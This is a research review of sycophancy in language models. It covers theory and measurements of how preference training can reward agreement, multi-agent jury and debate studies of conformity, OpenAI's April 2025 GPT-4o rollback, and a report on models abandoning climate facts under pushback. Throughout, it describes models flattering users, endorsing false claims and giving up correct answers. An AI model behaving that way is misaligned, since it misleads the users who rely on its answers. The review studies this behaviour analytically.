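The last two columns correspond to DPO with $\beta$ at 0.3 and 0.1. At the optimum, a 60:40 preference among raters can turn an occasional fault into a nearly constant one. In the top row, the same amount of training makes the model *less* agreeable. In this simple case, more training makes the change larger, but its direction depends on the data.

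Even that rule fails when answers within a group differ in quality. Suppose every endorsement has a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections get 0 and the other 5%, perhaps the clearest explanations, get 3. Endorsements have the higher average reward (1 against 0.15). The endorsement rate rises from 30% to 37% at $k=1$ but falls to 13% at $k=2$, because strong optimization favors the few answers with the highest reward, which here are corrections. Shapira and colleagues give a general version of this example, so under their theory, more training can make a model first more sycophantic and then less.

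The link between raters' preferences and the reward is also less certain than the 60:40 case suggests, because human preferences can be inconsistent in ways that no single set of scores reproduces. For such cases, Shapira and colleagues prove that the average reward gap is at least the bias in the data minus $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting choices on mixed pairs and all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With $\delta=0.1$, an average error of 4 percentage points lowers this bound by 0.44, which is more than the bias of 0.41. The gap might well still be positive, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

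### The proposed penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever the model endorses a false claim, with

$$\lambda=\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{1}{k}\log\frac{M_1}{M_0}\Big).$$

In the 60:40 case, $\lambda$ is 0.41 at every strength of optimization, which exactly cancels the raters' bias toward agreement. The resulting model is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced among all models that are no more sycophantic than the original. This correction returns the endorsement rate to 30%, its level before preference training, but doesn't lower it any further.

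A developer using the penalty would need to know which prompts contain false claims and have a program that detects agreement. Agreement is often implicit, and during training a model could learn to agree in ways the program misses. If the developer mistakes a user's valid objection for a false claim, the penalty trains the model to resist a correction it should accept. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward when choosing among sampled answers.

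### The first measurements

As early as 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic compared models of different sizes after different numbers of RLHF steps. Simulated users introduced themselves as holding a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked a multiple-choice question about it. Later papers disagree about what the study found. According to Yao and colleagues, large pretrained models already agreed with the user, and RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. *Not One Belief* (2026) says the study found that agreement grows with both model size and RLHF. Only the second reading supports the argument that preference training rewards agreement, and the first would count against a simple version of it. Yao and colleagues also cite a 2023 rerun of the language-research questions on OpenAI's base models, which hardly agreed with users at all, so the amount of agreement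 before RLHF seems to differ between developers too.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these labels correctly predicted 71.3% of the crowdworkers' choices on unseen pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

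Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of a rater's choice, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but an advantage of that size matters more than it sounds, as the middle row of the table above shows. The main weakness of this measure is that an answer may match the user's beliefs because the user is right.

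The same researchers then varied the strength of optimization. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and a reward model picks one, so a larger N strengthens selection without changing the weights. They sampled up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and scored them with the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They also tracked sycophancy during reinforcement learning for Claude 2 and for an older 52-billion-parameter model with a different reward model. Their three measures were whether the model praised an argument more when the user liked it (feedback), whether its accuracy changed with the user's guess (answer), and whether it repeated a user's misattribution of a poem (mimicry).

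Under best-of-N sampling, answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as N increased. Feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. For the older model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry showed no clear trend. Mimicry therefore changed in opposite directions under best-of-N sampling and Claude 2's reinforcement learning, although both used the same reward model. The covariance formula allows this because it depends on the answers the starting model tends to give, and the two experiments started from different models. But nobody could have predicted the direction from the reward model alone.

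A drop in sycophancy during training doesn't rule out that the reward model favors some sycophantic answers. When Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers before the conversation, the same reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers than it did without the request. They also note that sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, and argue that training with a reward model that strongly discouraged it should have removed it.

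The early evidence that preference optimization changes behaviour concerns deference and flattery, since none of these three measures tests capitulation. Sharma and colleagues did test capitulation in five finished assistants, which changed their first answers after "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" on between 32% (GPT-4) and 86% (Claude 1.3) of questions. But all five had been trained on human feedback, so the test included no model without that training for comparison.

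The last experiment in "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" compared persuasive endorsements of 266 misconceptions with corrections. The Claude 2 reward model preferred the endorsement to a bare correction 95% of the time. But the bare correction was a single sentence such as "That seems wrong to me," while the endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts, so the preference may be largely for detailed writing. The reward model usually preferred corrections that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the endorsement 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because they were judging somebody else's mistake, some of their errors may come from being unable to tell which answer was true rather than from a wish to please or be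 pleased.

### Whether preference data carry the tilt

If the argument is right, preference training should increase agreement only where raters favour agreement with *false* claims. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested this by grading how agreeable each answer was and how valid the user's claim was in three preference datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from people comparing answers to their own questions; and Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

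| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed, the preference for agreement is strong when the user is right about a fact and weak when the user is wrong on a moral or personal matter, so much of the effect in their regression probably came from raters rewarding answers that agreed with something true. Chatbot Arena seems to fit the theory far better, while training on Community Alignment would, if anything, reduce a model's tendency to agree.

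Rewarding appropriate agreement could still do harm. *From Preference Data to Personalization* points out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. The formal argument leaves out this effect because it assumes a reward model with unlimited data and treats every prompt separately. The effect may be important in real models, which have to generalise from some prompts to others. Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy can increase even when the preference data do not favour agreement.

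Shapira and colleagues suggest a reason for the differences between datasets. A rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer an answer that endorses it, because that answer looks correct. They conjecture that this preference for agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Chatbot Arena's large gap on invalid claims fits the conjecture. HH-RLHF fits it less well, since its crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests themselves. The datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether the conjecture is right.

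Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models more directly. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it, then scored them all. Endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and corrections scored higher on most of them. Selecting the best of N answers increased sycophancy where endorsements scored higher and reduced it where corrections did, as the theory predicts. They used different system prompts to produce the two kinds of answer, so some of the gap in scores may reflect tone. They also found that a published model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the SFT model it was trained from. This agrees with the theory, though a single pair of checkpoints can't show that the higher scores for endorsements caused the difference.

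The choice of reward model probably also matters. Shapira and colleagues found similar rates of tilt toward agreement in three models of very different sizes, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) found large differences between reward models when a user suggested a wrong answer. On questions the models judged correctly without the suggestion, a DeBERTa model switched to the user's answer for 87% of one set of mathematics problems, while an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model switched for 12% of the questions in a different dataset. Within one model family, the 8-billion-parameter model switched less often than the 0.6-billion-parameter model on all four datasets, including 25% versus 60% of the time on the mathematics problems.

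Shapira and colleagues take their analysis as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or other models' judgements. This may backfire, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that language models used as evaluators favoured sycophantic answers about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### Objections as instructions

The theory describes how preference training multiplies the SFT model's odds of agreeing, but it doesn't explain where those odds came from. Yang and colleagues find that most of the sycophancy they measure is already present by the end of SFT. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) also found that sycophancy can increase without preference training. It compared Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, versions tuned on instructions with example answers and no human preferences, and found that this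 tuning significantly increased the repetition of users' opinions at every size.

That paper offered a different explanation. Instruction data may contain nothing that distinguishes an opinion from an instruction, so a model trained to do what users ask may treat "I think the answer is B" as a request for B. By the same reasoning, it may treat "I don't think that's right" as an order to produce another answer. This could happen even if the model has not learned that people enjoy agreement and is still as certain of its first answer as before.

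A result from Yao and colleagues fits this account. When an objection named an alternative, most tuned models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones, which they call compliance. A model that treated the objection as evidence should give up firm answers less often, while one that treated it as an order should give up both equally often. But the result can't rule out the preference account, because raters who rewarded every concession could produce the same pattern.

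Models seem to handle claims differently when a task depends on them. *Pander Score* (2026) compared ordinary conversation with instructions that take a doubtful claim for granted, such as a doctor's request for a report supporting a patient's discharge when the symptoms suggest the patient should stay. All 18 models accepted assumptions that they would have contested in conversation. Their scores for deference under instruction ranged from +12 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to +84 for Grok-4-1-fast. Accepting the claim is often right, as when a student asks for help defending an assigned side of a debate, which is partly why the habit would be hard to remove through training.

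Some of the tests also use challenges that can be read as instructions. One of the eleven challenges that Blank and colleagues use tells the model to "Acknowledge the mistake", and a model that obeys is at least partly following an order. This may also explain why the models that Kim and Khashabi tested gave in far more often to "The answer should be C" than to the formal answer-only message. The models did roughly what each message requested, since the casual one leaves little doubt about what the user wants and the formal one asks the model to consider its own earlier analysis before choosing.

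The instruction account explains other behaviour poorly. Yao and colleagues found that base models, which have had no instruction training, already give more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's, and a claim attributed to a third party isn't an order from the user. Assistants also become more positive when they read "I really like this argument", which doesn't ask them to change anything. Raters' preference for agreement remains the more natural explanation for this kind of flattery, known as feedback sycophancy, which rose in both of the reinforcement-learning runs that Sharma and colleagues followed. The instruction account is most useful for explaining capitulation under a direct objection, which the early optimization experiments left out.

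## Finished models deliberating in groups

If models concede because they treat a user's objection as an instruction, they might behave differently in a group where no participant has a user's authority. Ersoz uses a jury experiment to try to link models' behaviour in such a group to the amount of tuning. Ersoz concludes that the intensity of a model's RLHF, rather than its capability, mainly determines whether it deliberates or only appears to.

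### A jury of twelve agents

Each run stages the film's murder trial with twelve copies of one model as jurors. Each juror receives the same eight items of evidence and a character with an occupation, prejudices, a way of speaking and arguments to raise. Another language model chooses who speaks next. The jurors vote every twelve turns, and the run ends when they are unanimous or when three votes in a row show no change. Ersoz ran each model three times in each of three versions of the setup. The first used the film's starting vote of eleven to one, the second kept the characters but assigned no votes, and the third added an instruction to weigh all the evidence and accept sound counterarguments.

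Seventeen of the eighteen runs ended in a hung jury. Each model had three runs of each version. GPT-4o's jurors changed their votes 3 times in the first version, 2 in the second and 3 in the third, while Llama-4-Scout's changed theirs 6, 10 and 18 times. The gap in the third version is hard to attribute to chance, since every Llama run had at least five changes and no GPT-4o run can have had more than three. In the first version, though, the models differed by only three vote changes.

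The only acquittal came from Llama-4-Scout in the version without assigned votes, after six changes of vote. Six changes can convert at most six of the twelve jurors, so at least six must already have favoured acquittal at the first poll. No lone dissenter won over the other eleven jurors in any run.

Counting vote changes is also a poor way to measure deliberation. Ersoz found that the amount of evidence the jurors cited did not predict how often they changed their votes, and attributed the changes to random sampling rather than argument. No control run had the jurors vote again without hearing anything new, so the data can't show which explanation is right. Llama's jurors also sometimes announced a unanimous verdict they had not reached and closed the scene with "THE END", so they may have changed their votes partly because they were following the exercise less closely.

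GPT-4o's steadiness, however, may come from playing its roles faithfully. Juror 3's description makes him loud, aggressive and absolutely certain of the defendant's guilt, and Juror 10 votes guilty out of bigotry. A model playing these men *should* ignore good arguments, even without an assigned vote, because the character descriptions remain. (A few descriptions instead favor changing votes, such as that of the house painter, whom a timing experiment persuades.) The same model also plays all twelve jurors, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o's jurors kept their votes because they were rigid or because its dissenter was unconvincing.

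Other work confirms that a debate's setup affects how much models agree. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had two agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B debate as committed contrarians. They often ended far apart with a neutral moderator but agreed noticeably more when the moderator's role was to build consensus, even though the debaters' training and instructions were the same in both cases.

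### Where the label "intense" comes from

The label comes from public descriptions of the two companies' methods, not from any measurement. Ersoz acknowledges that OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-4o.

Meta's description of its process only partly supports calling Llama-4-Scout lightly tuned. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports a "lightweight" round of SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then a lightweight round of DPO. Meta dropped more than half of its SFT data as too easy, because it had found that too much SFT and DPO restricted what the model could explore during reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning ran continuously, alternating between training the model and using it to select harder prompts. Meta gives no figure for the amount of reinforcement learning, and if that stage counts towards the total, Llama-4-Scout may not be lightly tuned.

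The same announcement mentions other differences that could matter. Llama-4-Scout uses only 17 billion of its 109 billion parameters for each token. Meta also worked to make its models respond to differing viewpoints "without passing judgment" and without favouring some views over others. Training with that aim might well make a model easier to persuade as a juror, regardless of the amount of training.

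Ersoz argues that capability cannot explain the result, because GPT-4o was more rigid despite being the more capable model. But this only rules out the idea that capability makes models more flexible. Capability could still make them more rigid, because a more capable model may start with a wider margin in favor of its first answer.

Ersoz proposes five to ten runs per version, models from more companies, and several sizes within one family. The extra runs would measure more precisely how these two models differ, but they wouldn't show why. Comparing sizes within a family would help isolate the effect of size, but it would show the effect of post-training only if the family also included models with different post-training.

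*Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models, measuring how often they adopted other participants' answers. Tuning reduced conformity in every model, by a large amount in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 but only slightly in Mistral and Qwen2, whose base versions already conformed little. Ersoz found an effect in the same direction. However, the tuned Llama 3 model conformed much less on subjects where it was more accurate (the correlation between accuracy and conformity across 57 subjects was −0.78), so tuned models may conform less mainly because they are more confident in their answers.

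### Stubborn after answering, compliant before

A single scale from rigid to flexible may not describe these models. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where readers decide who is to blame. The dilemmas were the ones commenters disagreed about most, and the models chose among five verdicts. Their instructions were to change a verdict if necessary, but not just to reach agreement.

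In the *synchronous* protocol, two models answer at the same time, then read each other's verdict and explanation and answer again, for up to four rounds. When GPT debated Claude, they initially disagreed on about 34% of the dilemmas. Claude changed its verdict in roughly five out of six of those debates, and GPT in about one in eleven. Against Gemini, GPT changed its verdict in six debates out of 1,000.

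In the *round-robin* protocol, the models speak in turn, so the second reads the first one's verdict before giving its own. When Claude spoke first, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement within one round, even though GPT had hardly ever yielded in the other protocol. When GPT spoke first, only 40% did. The two models agreed 66% of the time without seeing each other's answers, so Claude seems to have moved away from GPT's verdict after reading it.

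To separate these tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model in which the probability of a verdict $v$ is proportional to $e^{s(v)}$, with

$$s(v)=\theta_{m}(v)+\phi_{d}(v)+\alpha_m\,\mathbf{1}[v=v_{\text{own}}]+\gamma^{\text{prev}}_m\,n_{\text{prev}}(v)+\gamma^{\text{within}}_m\,n_{\text{within}}(v).$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the general preference of language model $m$ for a verdict, and $\phi_d$ is the effect of the dilemma on the verdict. The inertia $\alpha_m$ applies when $v$ is the verdict the model gave in the previous round. One $\gamma$ term measures conformity for each time $v$ appeared in earlier rounds, and the other for each time it has already appeared in the current round. The table gives the factor by which each term multiplies the odds of a verdict.

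| Model | Own previous verdict | Each appearance in earlier rounds | Each appearance in the current round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

GPT had the most inertia and also the most conformity within a round. If GPT has blamed the writer of a post and another model opens the next round by blaming nobody, GPT's own last verdict multiplies the odds of blaming the writer by 8.31, and the verdict it has just read multiplies the odds of blaming nobody by 9.20. The two effects nearly cancel. If both models answer at the same time, only the first factor applies, and GPT seems very reluctant to change its verdict. In the terms used for conversations with users, GPT readily *defers* to a view it reads before answering but seldom *capitulates* once it has answered.

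These traits don't always go together. DeepSeek-V3.2 had somewhat more inertia than GPT (a factor of about 9.9), but a verdict already given in the current round roughly halved the odds that DeepSeek would choose it.

The inertia estimates need some care because $\phi_d$ is the same for all the language models. If GPT has a settled view of a particular dilemma, the equation can only capture it in $\alpha$. The models' answers outside debate show some sign of this. GPT's solo verdicts matched its first verdict in a debate about 86% of the time, compared with 75% for Claude and 54% for Gemini, the same order as their inertia, though the wording of the debate prompt seems to explain part of Gemini's mismatch. GPT may therefore have kept its verdicts because it preferred them by wider margins, rather than because it was reluctant to contradict itself.

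The study also gives reason to doubt that flexibility improves deliberation. In synchronous debates against the three main models, Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict more often than any other model (45% of the time), yet its debates failed to reach agreement about twice as often as those of the 70-billion-parameter version. It often switched to a verdict other than its opponent's.

### Which changes the group causes

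An agent that changes its answer during a group discussion may have been persuaded by an argument, been swayed by how many others disagreed, or just answered differently on being asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities with groups of five GPT-4o agents. The agents first answered 4,900 hard multiple-choice questions independently. On 1,040 of the questions where they disagreed, each agent then reconsidered, always starting from its own first answer, under three conditions: alone, after seeing the other agents' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

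Agents changed their answers in 37% of the 5,200 cases (1,040 questions times five agents) when they reconsidered alone. In 29% of the remaining 3,277 cases, the agent switched to another agent's answer after seeing the answers without reasoning, which Hao and colleagues call *strict conformity*. In another 487 cases, the agent kept its answer under both of these conditions and switched to a peer's answer only when that answer came with reasoning.

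| What accompanied the change | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' reasoning as well | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Most of the net improvement came from reconsidering alone. The changes that required reasoning seem most likely to reflect real persuasion, but slightly more of them were harmful than helpful.

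The table's categories are less distinct than they appear, because an agent that keeps its answer once might change it on another try. On a different set of 198 science questions, GPT-4o gave different answers to identical requests in 22% of pairs, with no mention of peers. Some of the 960 cases of "strict conformity" must therefore be changes that would have happened anyway. The wording of the request also affects how often answers change. On the same science questions, an instruction to reconsider changed 17% of answers, while a neutral request to answer again changed 9%.

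An agent can correct a mistake by listening to its peers only if at least one of them is right, and about half of the agents that were wrong and stable had no correct peer. Hao and colleagues therefore compared correct agents with wrong agents that had at least one correct peer, after adjusting for how many peers shared the agent's first answer. Seeing only their peers' answers led about 24% of the correct agents to adopt a wrong answer and 33% of the wrong agents to adopt the right one. When the agents also saw their peers' reasoning, these figures rose to 32% and 40%. The reasoning made agents more likely to change their answers but no better at choosing when to change them, much as Kim and Khashabi found when a user supplied the reasoning.

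Exchanging reasoning did not improve the group's decisions either. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 76.2% of the time at first, 77.35% after the agents reconsidered alone, and 77.35% after a full exchange of reasoning, which used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected 107 majority decisions and made another 107 wrong.

Hao and colleagues also tested how much the content of an argument matters, using 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. A single peer gave a wrong answer with different kinds of support. GPT-4o accepted the answer 65% of the time when the peer only asserted that it was correct, 78% when the peer added generic text that did not help solve the problem, and 87% when the peer gave a plausible but false explanation. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were 24%, 12% and 37%. Compared with bare assertion,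 generic text made GPT-4o more likely to accept the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely, while a false explanation made both more likely. GPT-4o's higher overall rates mean little, given how the cases were chosen. The differences within each model are more informative, although the more elaborate messages were also longer.

These results are difficult to reconcile with Ersoz's picture of GPT-4o as rigid. GPT-4o changed about one vote per jury in Ersoz's study, but here it changed 37% of its answers without any input from peers and 51% after reading its peers' reasoning. This may be partly because copies of GPT-4o already disagreed on these questions, so it probably favored its initial answers by only small margins, and because it had not been given a character to play. But if heavy RLHF had taught GPT-4o that abandoning a stated position is undesirable, as Ersoz suggests, some of that reluctance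 should appear here too.

### What changes besides the stated answer

Even when peers cause an agent to change its answer, the agent may still represent the facts behind its old one. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, tested for this with questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, a model has to get from the building to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. After the agent answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, without mentioning any country, and the agent answered again.

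Ni and Zou examined the model's middle and later layers just before it gave its second answer. They used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates internal activity into the words the model is likely to produce. They measured how often the intermediate step ("Spain") ranked among the top 100 tokens, then subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity. A difference of zero means the lens detected no trace of that step. They repeated the test with the agent's own first answer hidden from the conversation.

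| Model | Gave in, own answer visible (%) | Gave in, own answer hidden (%) | Trace after giving in, visible | Trace after giving in, hidden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 89 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 73 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25 | 36 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 71 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that gave in still represented the original intermediate step to a measurable degree. Only 14 of these agents, all running on Qwen3.6-27B, had yielded on a question about a capital, so the result comes mainly from other kinds of question, such as which country a person was born in, where the intermediate step is the city of birth. The question still contains the starting point, and the model may work out the intermediate step afresh while producing a different answer, so the result does not mean that the agents secretly believed their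 first answer. The two Qwen models could still use the intermediate step. When Ni and Zou artificially strengthened it, the original answer came back in up to 41% and 19% of cases, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated entity. The same intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

A trace near zero is harder to interpret. In a separate test, a coordinator ordered the agents to report a given answer whatever they believed. The trace then fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and almost to zero in the other three models, although nobody had tried to persuade them. Llama's low trace under peer pressure therefore doesn't show that its peers convinced it. In Qwen3.5-4B, the trace was 0.85 under peer pressure but 0.25 under orders, which suggests that yielding to a majority is not simply obedience.

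Qwen3.5-4B gave in to its peers 8% of the time when it could see its first answer and 89% of the time when it could not, with the same weights, questions and peers. A researcher who tested it only with the answer visible would conclude that it rarely conforms. Llama conformed less when its first answer was hidden, so seeing that answer does not make every model more resistant to its peers.

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found that models changed what they said about each other's arguments but usually kept their answers. Committees of two or three models discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys, with an instruction at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71 to 96% of friendly replies and 10 to 19% of hostile ones, depending on the committee. Yet they changed their answer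 in only about 5% of turns in two-member debates, and ended with the answer they had started with in 92 to 97% of cases.

Privately instructing one member to argue the opposite side had little effect on how often the other member changed its answer. It did so in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction, even though strong agreement in its replies fell from 50% to 6%. One of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, did become less attached to its reasoning, rating its own earlier statement 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.8 when neutral filler replaced the opponent's argument. A count of changed votes would not show this shift. Because the questions have no correct answers, keeping an opinion here is not a failure to deliberate.

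Qian also measured how much a model's confidence in its first answer rises when that answer appears in the conversation. The probability Qwen3.8-27B gave its chosen option rose from 46% without the answer to 93% with it. For another model, Inkling, it rose from 78% to 99%. Qian measured this with the models' reasoning switched off, which may exaggerate the increase, since the models had reasoned before choosing. Still, much of a model's margin for its chosen option in a debate may come from having already stated it, so a protocol that collects answers before discussion will tend to make models look firm.

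### What comparisons across vendors can show

Models in mixed groups also respond to who their peers are. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed twelve open-weight models a wrong answer that seven peers agreed on. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, and 6.9% when the peers were labeled as coming from a different model family. With arbitrary labels, models in "Group Blue" followed a "Group Green" majority only 4.2% of the time. In a debate between named products from different companies, a model may therefore seem firm partly because of its opponent's name. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects.

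Comparing finished models is still useful for some purposes. Someone assembling a panel of agents needs to know that GPT-4.1 follows whoever speaks first, whatever the cause. Results from a single model can also refute a general claim. GPT-4.1 conformed more than the other two models in round-robin debates, so if it is as heavily trained as people assume, heavy preference training does not always make models rigid.

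For questions about whether training explains a difference between vendors' models, the sample size is the number of models, not the number of conversations. Ersoz's eighteen runs used two models, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen's more than 30,000 debates used six. A difference in architecture, pretraining data or the aims of post-training would fit Ersoz's vote counts just as well as a difference in the amount of post-training. Adding models from other companies would help only if the amount of post-training varied independently of these other factors, which outsiders can seldom check.

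A better test would start from one base model, vary only its post-training, and have each version deliberate with the same scripted peers, with a control for answers that change even without peer input. Among group studies, work on persuasion-balanced training comes closest. This training rewards a model for both accepting good arguments and resisting bad ones, and the work compares debate teams built from differently trained versions of the same model.

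## Released assistants under pushback from users

Developers sometimes run something close to that test by accident, when they update a product and then withdraw the update. OpenAI did so in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what went into the update and how it passed review.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

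OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

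ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

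The ratings could have done harm by rewarding agreement, as the theory of reward amplification predicts, or just by diluting the primary signal. In an invented example, a model endorses a false claim 30% of the time before reinforcement learning, and the primary signal scores endorsements 0.4 lower than corrections. At the optimum, with $k=10$, training cuts the rate to 0.8%. If a second signal unrelated to agreement takes half the weight, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and the rate comes out at 5.5%, seven times as high, even though neither signal rewards sycophancy. If the second signal instead favours endorsements by 0.4, the gap disappears and the rate stays at 30%.

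OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its deployment process had no evaluation of sycophancy, and the results of its other automated tests generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions in normal use, seemed to like it. The measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used for the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to pass. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

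Because OpenAI went back to the old version, the episode is fairly good evidence that the update as a whole caused the change, but much weaker evidence that the thumbs ratings did. The same update also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data, among other things. Three changes that can each be present or absent make eight possible versions, and the public saw only two. Comparing those two can't separate the seven possible effects: one for each change alone, one for each pair, and one for all three together. OpenAI suspects a combined effect, since each change had looked beneficial individually. It tests many adjustments separately before merging them, so it was better placed than outsiders to find out which ones mattered, but without a sycophancy test, those trials couldn't have shown this at the time.

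It is also doubtful that the withdrawn version had more post-training than the one that replaced it. Each of the five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year involved new post-training, so the episode mainly compares two heavily tuned versions with different mixtures of rewards. Because of these updates, a result for "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT needs a date, though Ersoz's jury study treats the model's RLHF as a fixed property. OpenAI also published no rates. It described flattery and emotional validation, and a model could flatter and validate users more without giving up correct answers any more easily.

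The Sunday-night fix changed ChatGPT's behaviour without changing the model's weights, so an outside tester who compared Saturday's answers with Monday morning's would have measured the effect of a prompt. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the rollback, OpenAI likewise promised changes to both training techniques and system prompts.

### Climate facts under three kinds of pressure

At the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report on language models giving up correct facts under pushback. The researchers challenged climate answers that 15 models had got right, first with simple disagreement, then with a claim of expertise, and finally with fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, and roughly eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement, according to the UN news report carried by Global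 Issues, *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. If the models started with 90 to 100% of the answers right, they abandoned 31 to 39% of their correct answers.

If answers never changed back, the first objection lowered the models' accuracy by about 25 to 28 points, and the claimed expertise and fabricated evidence together lowered it by another 6 or 7. The eight-in-ten figure therefore does not mean that a first objection succeeds 80% of the time.

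The smaller losses at later challenges also don't show that fabricated evidence has little force. If a model starts with 90 right answers out of 100 and loses 26 at the first objection, the later challenges test only the remaining 64, which are presumably the ones with the widest margins over the alternatives. Losing 7 of those is a rate of 11%, compared with 29% at the first step, but the two rates apply to different sets of answers. To compare kinds of pressure, researchers would have to apply each one to a fresh set of questions.

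Some of the changes at the first step may not be concessions, since models sometimes change an answer just because they are asked again, as GPT-4o did in the group experiment by Hao and colleagues.

Press accounts differ on how much the models conceded. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that after repeated prompting every model confirmed false statements, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Global Issues reports that every model gave way but that only some could be pushed into endorsing such claims. The Global Issues account fits better with evidence, discussed below, that assistants rarely give up the central fact of human-caused warming when a user asks for their opinion.

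UNESCO's lead author, Leona Verdadero, told reporters that the models align with what the user prefers instead of defending the facts. That probably explains much of the result, but the same report suggests that poor reasoning also contributes. The researchers had models judge whether given evidence supports or undermines a scientific claim, and the best of them were right only 71 to 77% of the time, according to Global Issues. Even without deferring to the user, a model that misjudges about a quarter of the evidence it sees will sometimes accept a fabricated study because it fails to recognize that the study is irrelevant.

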